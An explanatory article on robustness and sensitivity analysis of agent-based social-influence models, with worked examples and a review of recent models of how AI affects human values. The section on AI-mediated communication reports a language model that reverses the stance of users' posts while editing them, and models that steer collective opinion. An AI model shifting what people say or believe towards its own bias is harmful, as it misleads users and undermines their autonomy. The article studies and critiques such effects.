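# Robustness and global sensitivity analysis of agent-based social influence models, including models of AI and human values

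## What do models of social influence assume?

Models of social influence describe mathematically how people change their opinions, beliefs or values in response to those of others, and are usually run as computer programs. Social scientists and mathematicians wrote the first ones in the 1950s and 1960s, and physicists and computer scientists later joined them. Researchers use the models to study why groups agree, split or drift to extremes, and since 2025 also to predict how artificial intelligence will affect human values. A model's conclusion may follow from the social mechanism under study or from an arbitrary modelling decision. Two methods help researchers distinguish these cases. Robustness analysis, from the philosophy of science, compares models that share a mechanism and differ in everything else. Global sensitivity analysis, from statistics, varies many inputs of a model together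 and measures how much of the variation in the results comes from each.

Most of these models are agent-based. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, define an agent-based model as one that represents each entity and each interaction between entities individually, whereas other kinds of model use averages or a single typical person. An agent here is little more than a number, where 0 might mean complete rejection of a proposal and 1 complete support. The program gives every agent a starting opinion, a set of others it can meet, and an updating rule, which is a formula for changing its opinion after it meets other opinions. The program then applies the rule repeatedly while the researcher watches the population. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, reduce a model to a network, a list of starting opinions, an update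 function, and a statement of whether agents update all at once or in turn.

### Four updating rules

The oldest rule is averaging, often named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of agent i in round t, and aᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i gives to the opinion of agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. Then

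xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Under assimilative influence, an agent always moves towards the opinion it meets. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show that the whole group must end in agreement, whatever its starting opinions, if every two agents both give some weight to a common third agent. Predicted consensus was an early problem for the field because real communities do not all converge. As Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) recount in *Models of Social Influence*, the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get two opposed camps out of such a model. The later rules are largely answers to his question.

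Friedkin and Johnsen kept the averaging but left each agent partly attached to its first opinion. A number gᵢ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the attachment:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

If gᵢ = 0 for everyone, this is plain averaging. With positive attachment, disagreement can last. Hegselmann and Krause cite a group of four whose opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the attachment, the same weights would have brought all four to a single opinion.

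Bounded confidence drops a different part of the averaging model, the fixed weights. An agent ignores opinions further away than a set distance ε and takes the plain average of the rest, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = the mean of xⱼ(t) over all agents j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

This is Hegselmann and Krause's version, in which all agents update at the same time. In another well-known version, by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, agents meet in pairs, and if their opinions are close enough, each moves part of the way towards the other's.

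Under repulsive influence, finally, an agent moves away from opinions that are too distant. Flache and colleagues illustrate it with a rule for an agent i that meets an agent j on a scale from 0 to 1:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ(1 − 2|xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)|)(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

The constant μ sets how fast opinions change. The first bracket is positive when the two opinions are less than half the scale apart, so the agent moves towards the other's opinion, and negative when they are further apart, so it moves away. Jager and Amblard (2004) introduced an earlier form in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*. It has two thresholds, with attraction below the lower one, repulsion above the upper one, and no effect in between. They took it from social judgement theory, a psychological account of persuasion from 1961 that had been tested mostly in small laboratory groups.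 All four rules have some backing of this kind in psychology, but Flache and colleagues' review of the field found little work that checked the models against real changes of opinion.

### The same three agents under each rule

In this example, three agents start at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Each can meet both of the others, and all of them update at once. For averaging, each agent gives weight ½ to itself and ¼ to each of the others. The Friedkin-Johnsen row of the table uses the same weights and an attachment of ½.

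| Updating rule | After one round | Where the agents end |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.375, 0.450, 0.575 | 0.467, 0.467, 0.467 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, g = ½ | 0.238, 0.425, 0.738 | 0.257, 0.429, 0.714 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 |
| Repulsive influence, μ = ¼ | 0.01, 0.37, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Under averaging, the agent with the lowest opinion moves to ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.375. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, from 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.05 and so on, so all three agents approach the mean of their starting opinions. If agents stay attached to their first opinions, the gap stops shrinking at about 0.46.

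The bounded confidence model settles after one round. The two lower agents are 0.3 apart, just within the limit, so both move to 0.25. The third is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, beyond the limit, so it never moves.

With repulsion, each agent responds to both others, and the two shifts are added. The lowest agent is 0.3 from the middle one, which gives a factor of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and 0.8 from the highest, which gives −0.6. Its total shift is ¼ × (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8) = −0.09, so it drops to 0.01. The highest agent would rise to 1.02, which is off the scale, so the program has to cut it back to 1. The middle agent starts exactly half the scale from the highest agent, where the factor is 0, so at first only the lowest agent moves it. It drops to 0.37, where the highest agent starts to repel it too, and it reaches 0 by the fifth round.

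So the same starting population ends in consensus, lasting disagreement, two separate groups or opposite extremes, depending on one line of code. Other lines matter too, which makes these models harder to interpret.

### Everything else a modeller has to decide

The order of updating can determine whether agents reach consensus, even when their tolerance and starting opinions are the same. With ε at 0.6 in the example, if all three agents update together, they move to 0.25, 0.467 and 0.65. They are then all within ε of one another, and they agree on 0.456 in the next round. If they instead meet in pairs and settle on the midpoint, the result depends on which pair meets first. If the two lower agents meet first, they move to 0.25, the third is left 0.65 away, and the group is permanently split. If the two upper agents meet first, they move to 0.65, the lowest is 0.55 away, and the group reaches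 consensus.

Weimer, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics*, found that published models use many different schedules and seldom justify them. They also deliberately biased a model's results by changing only the schedule. However, Flache and colleagues cite work in which varying how many agents meet at once under bounded confidence did not change the main conclusions. Both findings can hold if changing the schedule alters how a particular population ends up but not the broad pattern that less tolerance produces more groups. Under other rules, the order of updates can determine whether opinions settle at all. Koglin, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, replaced the average in the bounded-confidence model with rules based on rank. With the median, opinions always settle. With some more general rank rules, one sequence of updates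 settles opinions from any starting point, while another can make them cycle.

The network determines who can meet whom. It may be complete, as in the example, or a grid, or a copy of real ties from social media. Jager and Amblard moved their agents from free mixing to a grid with four neighbours each and still got the same three kinds of outcome: one group, two extremes, or several groups. Population size can also affect the outcome, though few readers would think of it as an assumption about society. When Jager and Amblard raised the number of agents on the grid from 2,500 to 10,000, in a setting that had produced uniformity, they got a patchwork of regions with different attitudes.

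Modellers also choose how to measure an opinion. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists formats ranging from yes or no, through five-point and eleven-point survey scales, to continuous intervals and sets of opinions on several issues. The format limits which influence rules are possible, because some opinions, such as party names, cannot be averaged. It can also change the results. According to Flache and colleagues, averaging on a continuous scale leads to consensus on any connected network, whereas agents who hold one of two opinions and copy the majority of their neighbours can settle into stable regions that disagree.

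Noise represents any change in opinion not caused by social influence, and its form affects whether separate groups persist. Under bounded confidence, if every agent's opinion shifts slightly at random, separate groups eventually drift close enough to influence each other and merge. If agents instead occasionally pick a completely new opinion at random, the same review reports that a suitable rate of such jumps can keep the groups from disappearing.

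The remaining assumptions are where the agents start and when the run stops. In the repulsion example, if the middle agent starts at 0.55 instead of 0.4, it finishes at 1 instead of 0, so the majority ends up at the opposite pole. If it starts at exactly 0.5, it never moves. If it starts at 0.4 but the program stops after two rounds, the agents stand at 0, 0.30 and 1, which could be mistaken for a final split into three camps. Stopping too early is also a risk in larger models. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2025) lists long-lived transient states, which look final for a long time and then dissolve, among the known features of the bounded-confidence model.

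### Core assumptions, auxiliary assumptions and two ways to go wrong

Galán and colleagues sort all these decisions into two kinds. The modeller intends a core assumption to represent the mechanism under study. The modeller needs an auxiliary assumption (Galán and colleagues call it "accessory") to run or solve the model, but does not expect it to explain the result. In a study of whether intolerance of distant views divides a society, the confidence limit ε is core, and the grid, the schedule and the stopping time are auxiliary. The label depends on the purpose of the study, so the network is core in a study of whether segregated neighbourhoods divide a society.

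The same paper distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. The first, an error, is a mismatch between what the author thinks the program does and what it does. The simplest case is a loop that the programmer meant to run over all the agents but that covers only some of them. The example above can produce a subtler error. Computers ordinarily store most decimal fractions as close approximations, and in the standard double-precision format 0.4 − 0.1 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which is more than 0.3. A program that applies the bounded-confidence rule exactly as written with ε = 0.3 will therefore treat the two lower agents as too far apart, move no agents, and report three groups instead of the two that exact arithmetic gives.

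Floating-point errors also arise outside made-up examples. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, concluded that work on the bounded-confidence model must use exact fractions instead of floating-point arithmetic. Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts traced a population of "ghost" agents in a published land-use model to floating-point errors. These agents were visible to some parts of the program but not to others.

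An artefact is a result caused by an auxiliary assumption that the author wrongly thought did not matter, even though the program does exactly what the author intended. *The Effect of a Toroidal Opinion Space on Opinion Bi-Polarisation* (Pijpers, Meylahn and Mandjes, 2026) illustrates how one could arise. Most modellers place opinions on a scale with two ends and seldom discuss the choice. Pijpers and colleagues ran one model on such a scale and again on a scale that wraps round like a clock face, so that no position is extreme. The model had 100 agents on a grid, each with opinions on three issues and eight possible positions per issue, and they ran each setting 1,000 times. When there was no confidence limit (a distance in opinion beyond which agents ignore each other), all runs ended in consensus on both scales. With a limit of 8 units, out of a possible 21, about 60 per cent of runs still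 reached consensus on the scale with ends, but none did on the wrap-round scale.

Many real issues do have extremes, so the ordinary scale may well represent them better. But an author who used only that scale, saw consensus in most runs and attributed it to the agents' tolerance alone would have reported an artefact. Checking the code would not have exposed the mistake, because the code was correct; someone had to change the assumption and run the model again.

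Whether a failure is an error or an artefact depends on what the author believed about the model. Rounding is an error if the author thought the computer was using exact numbers. If the author knew about the rounding and judged it harmless, the same three groups are an artefact. Galán and colleagues add that an artefact stops being one once someone discovers it, because the assumption behind it is then known to be part of the explanation.

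Published models contain many such assumptions, and Flache and colleagues warn that even "seemingly innocent" changes to them can alter predictions profoundly. When a simulated society ends in agreement, in hostile camps or in values that no longer change, the result may come from the mechanism the modeller meant to study or from a choice made to get the program running.

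## What do current models predict about AI and human values?

Several research groups have added an AI system to agent-based models of social influence to study its effect on beliefs and values. Most of the results are pessimistic. In one model, a population becomes certain of something false. In another, people's values fall behind a changing world. In a third, average opinion drifts towards the bias of a writing tool, and in a fourth, human thinking and data quality decline together. The researchers varied only some of the assumptions behind these results.

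### Users who hear their own beliefs back from an AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models N agents trying to estimate the same unknown number μ. In every round, each agent measures μ with some random error. The agent pools its own measurements into a private belief, then combines that with what it hears from others to form an aggregate belief. Other agents can see only the aggregate belief. Each belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures how confident the agent is.

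Write pᵢ for the precision of agent i's private belief, qᵢ for the precision of its aggregate belief, and wᵢⱼ for its trust in agent j. Then

qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + wᵢ₁q₁(t) + … + wᵢₙqₙ(t)

An agent therefore adds other agents' confidence to its own, after multiplying each contribution by a trust weight. Its new estimate is the average of its private estimate and theirs, each weighted by the confidence it contributes to this sum. Agent i ignores agent j if the trust weight is 0, takes j's stated confidence at face value if it is 1, and discounts it if the weight is in between. The trust matrix contains all these weights, which need not add up to 1, so confidence can build up without limit. This cannot happen in DeGroot's averaging model, because its agents have no level of confidence.

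For human-AI interaction, one agent is the AI and the other N−1 are its users. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and users do not talk to one another. With three users the trust matrix is:

| Listener | AI | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
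| User C | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody tracks where a belief came from, so a user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although the AI formed it partly from that user's own earlier belief. The user counts that belief twice, the AI learns the resulting belief, and the mistake repeats in the next round.

Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are 0.2. One extra unit of confidence in every user's belief gives the AI 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. Each user then takes 0.2 × 20 = 4 units back from the AI. One unit has become four without any new evidence, and the next round trip makes it sixteen. If both weights are 0.05, the unit comes back as a quarter of a unit and the echo dies away. Each round trip multiplies confidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂, so the dividing line is

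(N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Every agent's estimate converges to μ with probability 1 at or below this threshold, and with probability 0 above it. Above the threshold, new measurements add to confidence at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially, so new evidence soon has almost no effect. In the formal model, Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a group becomes permanently confident in a false estimate. (Their printed theorem refers to the private belief, which always converges to the truth, but the proof concerns the aggregate belief.) They ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. The runs converged towards the truth at 0.9 and still tended towards it at 1.0, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

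With N = 101, lock-in follows if both weights exceed 0.1. The paper calls this a relatively weak condition, but it looks weak because N is so large. According to a footnote, people may trust each member of a big group less, and an AI system could likewise trust each user less as the number of users grows. If the AI divides a fixed total trust T equally among its users, then λ₁ = T/(N−1) and the condition becomes Tλ₂ > 1. This no longer depends on population size, so a system with millions of users is no closer to lock-in than one with ten.

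The size of the error in the final belief also matters. According to the model's equations, later measurements carry less weight in the final estimate. When the product is 1.1, the weight halves about every 15 rounds, so the group settles near the average of a fair amount of early evidence. When the product is 4, the weight halves every round, so the final estimate depends almost entirely on the first few measurements. The errors have no preferred direction in either case. A separate difficulty is that μ is a quantity with a right answer. Qiu and colleagues' verbal definition of lock-in also covers values, but the theorem has no counterpart to μ for a value on which there is no fact to measure.

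### Diversity in real conversations with ChatGPT

The same paper includes a simulation with GPT-based agents and a test on WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models. It covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and selected the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity mainly by drawing random pairs of these concepts and finding the size of the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

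They predicted that diversity in users' messages would fall over time, and that it would start falling faster whenever a new version of a GPT model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one.

The evidence that diversity fell over time is mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Three of the six measures the team tried showed a significant increase for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rise was not limited to one measure. Users may have moved their more specialised work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues note that this would not explain the difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest that people may have been discovering more uses for the models.

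The data supported the second prediction better. They cover three version changes, and on the main measure the trend bent downwards at all three. The evidence was weakest for the last change, to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, where only two of the six measures showed a significant downward bend and one bent upwards. The team then looked at the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for language, time and other characteristics. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

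These results only weakly support the double-counting model. They concern topics rather than beliefs, and ten people who ask about abortion may hold ten different views of it. The method for detecting bends assumes that everything else affecting the trend changes smoothly, but a new version can differ in ability and style as well as training data, all on the same day. Any of these differences could change what people write about without a feedback loop. WildChat also does not measure λ₁ or λ₂, so it cannot show which side of the threshold real users are on. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur, and call for randomised experiments.

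### Assistants that learn yesterday's values

A single AI shared by everyone is one possible arrangement. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, instead give each person a personal assistant. In their model V is the person's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions. All three are lists of numbers, 60 numbers long by default. In each step,

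M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)] + social influence + noise

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate and is unrelated to the trust weights in the previous model. w sets how strongly people learn from their environment, and α sets how strongly the assistant influences them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this is not standard usage and that α can be seen as a type of AI influence. Social influence draws each person towards the average of their neighbours. M is a running average of the person's past values, so when their values are changing, the assistant always pulls them back towards earlier ones.

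If we leave out the noise and the neighbours, and E moves in one direction at a constant speed v, the person and the assistant eventually move at speed v too, each a fixed distance behind E. The person's distance behind E is the tracking lag L, which we can derive in four steps.

1. The assistant moves λ(V − M) per step. This has to equal v, so the assistant trails the person by V − M = v/λ.
2. The person moves wL towards the environment in each step, and the assistant pulls them back by α(V − M) = αv/λ.
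3. The difference also has to equal v, so wL − αv/λ = v.
4. Solving for L gives L = (α + λ)v/(λw).

The paper's default values are α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. With these values, the assistant trails the person by 0.02 and pulls them back by 0.002 per step, which equals the distance they need to advance each step. Learning from the environment must therefore contribute 0.004 per step, which requires a lag of 0.004/0.05 = 0.08. Without the assistant, it would need to contribute only 0.002 per step, and the lag would be 0.04.

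In general, the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. A more influential assistant with α = 0.5 would raise the lag to 0.24, whereas one that updated its picture completely at every step (λ = 1) would leave it at 0.044 with the default α. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that total error, including errors on tasks that people delegate to the assistant, always rises with α, so within the model no fixed amount of influence is better than none. However, the person in this derivation still changes at the full speed v, and the lag stays constant.

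The size of this result depends on the auxiliary assumption that the environment changes in a constant direction. In the simulations, the environment takes its steps of 0.002 in random directions, so it often doubles back. Solving the two equations above for this kind of movement, again without noise or neighbours, gives a typical (root-mean-square) lag of about 0.0085 with the assistant and 0.0064 without. The assistant therefore increases the lag by about a third, rather than doubling it as it does when the direction is constant.

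### Recovery from a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated abrupt changes by moving E, the best set of values, by 0.8 in a random direction. They then counted the steps until average utility, which falls as values get further from E, returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α increased. It was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, meaning that the assistant was influential but had an outdated picture of its user.

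A more extreme test moved E by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. With α = 0.1 the population recovered quickly, but with α = 0.5 it stayed far from the new optimum. People's estimated use of their assistants remained high throughout, because use in the model depends on how closely the assistant matches the person, not on how well either matches the world. The paper calls this a "trust trap". However, use does not affect influence in the simulated equations, so a person who stopped using the assistant would still be influenced by it just as strongly.

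The paper describes the strongly influenced population as trapped, which is roughly what it means by value lock-in. Yet its appendix proves that, if the environment stops changing, every gap eventually closes as long as the parameters are positive. With λ and w at their defaults, the slowest part of the gap halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 steps with α = 0.1 and every 89 steps with α = 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, when the strongly influenced population would still have had more than a third of the gap left to close. It would have closed the rest in a longer run. Whether such a delay counts as lock-in depends on how long a step is in real life, which the paper does not specify.

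### An environment that people help to make

In the basic model the environment changes whatever people think. One variant lets institutions respond to people, so that E moves at its own speed v₀ but is also drawn towards the population's average values at a rate κ. People lag behind E, so they hold it back. Substituting the lag formula into the equation for E gives its new speed:

v = v₀ / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

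With κ at 0.05 and the other parameters at their defaults, the environment moves at half its original speed when nobody has an assistant and at a third of its original speed when everybody does. Tomašev and colleagues call the combined slowdown of people and institutions "double stagnation". In this example, much of the slowdown comes from tying institutions to public opinion, and the assistants add to it.

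In several appendices, the model varies who influences whom. In a random network, holding the assistants' pictures of 10 per cent of people fixed worsens the whole population's tracking by about 10 per cent. The harm is much greater in a scale-free network, where a few people have very many connections, if those people are the ones affected. In another appendix, the assistant filters what people learn about the world. Replacing half of the environmental signal with the assistant's picture of the user raises the default lag from 0.08 to 0.18.

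In the appendix on developer-set values, the assistant's picture is pulled both towards its user and towards a fixed set of values C chosen by the developer, which brings people permanently closer together. For example, if two groups have best values of +1 and −1, C is 0, and the pull towards C is as strong as the default learning rate, the groups end at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never interact. In the basic model, a personal assistant only delays change, because once conditions stop changing, it catches up with its user and its pull disappears.

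Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user is far from E. This sped up recovery in their simulations, but a real assistant could not observe E and would need a substitute. They also acknowledge that the model treats any direction the environment moves in as the right one. If society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, the same lag would be partly beneficial. They list other simplifications, including that everyone has access to an assistant, everyone has the same parameters, and nobody is born or dies.

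### AI that edits what people say to each other

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model AI as an intermediary in communication between people. To measure the AI's bias, they first asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning, and used text classifiers to score each post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's open model gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, all except atheism. It turned 61 per cent of posts opposing feminism into posts in favour of it, compared with 19 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The main analysis excludes these reversals on the grounds that few people would publish them.

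Their model of influence is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with one alteration. People respond to the edited version f(xⱼ) of a neighbour's opinion instead of to xⱼ itself:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁f(x₁(t)) + … + aᵢₙf(xₙ(t))]

In the simplest case f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so each edit moves an opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν. Let b be the average change that one round of editing makes to people's starting opinions. If everybody has the same attachment g and exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by

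b(1 − g) / [1 − m(1 − g)]

The shift can exceed b because people absorb edited opinions and express them again, and the AI edits them again. People's attachment to their first opinions, g, limits this process. With an average opinion of 0.5, ν = 0.8 and m = 0.9, a single edit moves the average by 0.03. The final shift is about 0.057 if g is 0.3, and 0.14 if g is 0.1.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then replaced the straight-line formula with curves estimated from gemma's actual edits, and ran the model on real networks from Twitter (about 81,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus. When the AI edited posts on abortion for 60 per cent of users, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. This model has an advantage over the others because they measured the AI's part in it. They did not measure how readers respond to edited posts,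 and they say a large study of real users would be needed to connect the model to actual opinion.

### Three averages and a claimed collapse

The last model has no individuals in it. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, follow three quantities: human cognitive capacity H, data quality Q and the capability of AI models M. People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI. With a dot for the rate of change,

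Ḣ = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

Q̇ = cH − dA + r_Q

Ṁ = eQ − fS + r_M

A stands for AI-generated content, which increases with both u and M, and S is synthetic noise, which increases with A. The r terms represent outside help such as education and data curation, and the remaining letters are positive constants. Wu and colleagues report three regimes: when u is low, all three quantities grow; when it is moderate, they settle; and when it is high, human cognition and data quality decline while models stabilise at a level the authors interpret as low in diversity. They describe a critical level of reliance at which the system moves from the first regime to the last.

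The equations as printed do not support the critical level that Wu and colleagues describe. The paper describes a loop in which cognition affects data, data affect models, and models affect cognition, but neither Q nor M appears in the equation for H. Human capacity settles at [a(1 − u) + r_H]/(bu), which falls smoothly as u rises, simply because they assumed that handing over thinking reduces capacity. For any fixed u above zero, the full system has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable, so there is no second state for it to tip into. Wu and colleagues locate the critical level where Q falls most steeply, but a smooth curve can have a steepest point without any change of regime. They tried three illustrative sets of parameters and present the model as conceptual, not as a quantitatively validated account of society.

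### Which updating rules the authors tried

| Model | Updating rule | What the authors varied |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Averaging, weighted by confidence and trust | Trust that differs between users and changes slowly |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Attraction to the assistant, neighbours and environment | Networks, type of environmental change, the assistant's sources and influence |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Friedkin-Johnsen, with edited messages | Form of the edits, networks, attachment and AI use that change over time |
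| Wu and colleagues | None, since the model has no individuals | Level of reliance on AI, three parameter settings |

All three models that represent individuals use assimilative influence, even when the AI's position is very far from a person's own. The papers do test other assumptions. Qiu and colleagues proved that lock-in still occurs with unequal and changing trust, provided that trust changes slowly and the sum over all users of the product of the two trust weights stays above a constant greater than 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues let people loosen their attachment to their opinions when their neighbours disagreed with them, and use AI less as their opinions became more extreme. The size of the shift then depended on both of these responses. Tsirtsis and colleagues left other rules of influence, including bounded confidence, to future work.

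Tomašev and colleagues came closest to changing the rule, with an appendix that gives an equation for bounded confidence but no results from it. The limit in that equation applies only between people, where it cannot alter the average lag in a shared environment. Two people close enough to influence each other pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the pulls cancel in the average. A limit between a person and their assistant could make a difference, because the person would stop responding once the assistant's picture was too far out of date. With the default parameters, the two are only 0.02 apart during steady change, so such a limit would matter mainly after a shock.

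## When does agreement among unrealistic models count as evidence?

To check whether a result is an artefact of an assumption, a modeller changes the assumption and runs the model again. The new assumption is often as unrealistic as the old one. If the result does not change, two false models agree, and it is not obvious why their agreement should count as evidence. Biologists and philosophers have argued about this since 1966, mostly over models of animals and plants, but the arguments apply equally to models of opinions.

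*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) started the debate. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, and then cannot tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but differ in how they simplify everything else. If they all give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Taylor, in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and adds that Levins never meant the method to guarantee truth.

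Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. Suppose a specialist scores 1 in a common condition, which makes up 60 per cent of the environment, and 0.1 in a rare one, which makes up the rest. A generalist scores 0.5 in both. If the two conditions are finely mixed in space, a population grows at the weighted average of its scores, so the specialist grows faster, at 0.64 against 0.5. If the conditions alternate over time, the scores multiply from one generation to the next. The specialist's typical growth is then 1^0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which is lower than the generalist's 0.5. Levins reached the same conclusion with a second model, which had a continuous range of environments, and a third, which represented a gene with two variants.

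Levins also gave an example of a result that fails. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, a species that multiplies faster (a higher r) has a smaller average population when K, the number the environment can support, varies. Another biologist had derived the same result from a different model, which had many predators and prey and no K. But Levins traced both results to a feature the models shared. In both, a high r also makes a population shrink faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended r to mean. The result can reverse if other animals eat a fixed share p of the population, which then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, for example, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins concluded that the theorem "cannot be asserted as a biological fact".

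The paper that recommended agreement among models also contained two models that agreed for a bad reason. The philosopher William Wimsatt named this danger "illusory robustness" in 1981. According to *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023), Wimsatt called a result robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent. The robustness is illusory when researchers presume that independence on weak evidence.

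### Three kinds of change

Philosophers now distinguish three types of robustness analysis by what the modeller changes. In parameter robustness analysis, the modeller changes the values of the model's parameters. Houkes and colleagues illustrate it with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard until enough of their neighbours belong to their own group. Segregated neighbourhoods form even if everybody is content with one third of their neighbours belonging to their own group. A parameter test would rerun the model with a larger board or population.

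Structural robustness analysis adds, removes or replaces an assumption. In one model of scientific communities, for example, scientists switched to whichever of two theories currently looked better. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja added inertia, so that scientists kept their preferred theory for a while after contrary evidence arrived. Representational robustness analysis changes the modelling technique, for example by replacing equations for populations with a simulation of individuals.

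In a bounded confidence model, changing the limit ε would be a parameter test, and changing the order of updates would be a structural test. Replacing the agents with an equation for the share of people at each opinion would be a representational test. Representational tests should give the most independence, because agent-based models and equations need different simplifications. They are also the rarest, and Houkes and colleagues acknowledge that positive examples are hard to find. The example philosophers discuss most is about fishing.

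### Predators, prey and a poison

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra described a population of prey, x, and a population of predators, y, with two equations:

ẋ = αx − βxy

ẏ = −γy + δxy

The dot means the rate of change. Prey multiply at rate α and die when they meet predators, at a rate set by β. Predators die at rate γ and multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by δ. The two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle.

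Dividing the first equation by x gives the growth rate per head of prey, α − βy. Over a full cycle the prey population returns to where it started, so this growth rate must average zero, and the average number of predators must be α/β. The same reasoning with the second equation gives an average prey population of γ/δ. So the predators' average depends on how fast prey breed, and the prey's average depends on how fast predators die.

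Now add a general biocide, something that kills both species, at rate m. Prey growth falls from α to α − m and predator mortality rises from γ to γ + m. As long as m is smaller than α, the new averages are

prey: (γ + m)/δ        predators: (α − m)/β

According to the Volterra principle, killing both predators and prey makes prey more common and predators rarer. An insecticide can therefore increase a pest if it also kills the pest's predators. Fishing also kills both predators and prey. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more abundant in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

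The derivation uses many false assumptions. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen, 2026) lists three: prey cannot hide, crowding among predators does not slow their growth, and the biocide affects both species in proportion. The third is easy to relax. If the biocide kills prey at rate p and predators at a different rate q, the average numbers of prey and predators become (γ + q)/δ and (α − p)/β, so the prey average still rises and the predator average still falls. If it kills only prey, the prey average does not change and the predator average falls.

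The table shows the results for the other assumptions, with α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a biocide of m = 0.2. The first row gives averages over a cycle, and the others give the levels at which the populations settle.

| Model | Prey and predators before | Prey and predators after |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 50 and 10 | 70 and 8 |
| Prey limited to 200 by their food supply | 50 and 7.5 | 70 and 4.5 |
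| 20 prey always in hiding | 70 and 14 | 90 and 10.3 |
| Predators crowd one another slightly (c = 0.05) | 100 and 10 | 110 and 8 |
| Predators crowd one another severely (c = 0.2) | 250 and 10 | 230 and 8 |

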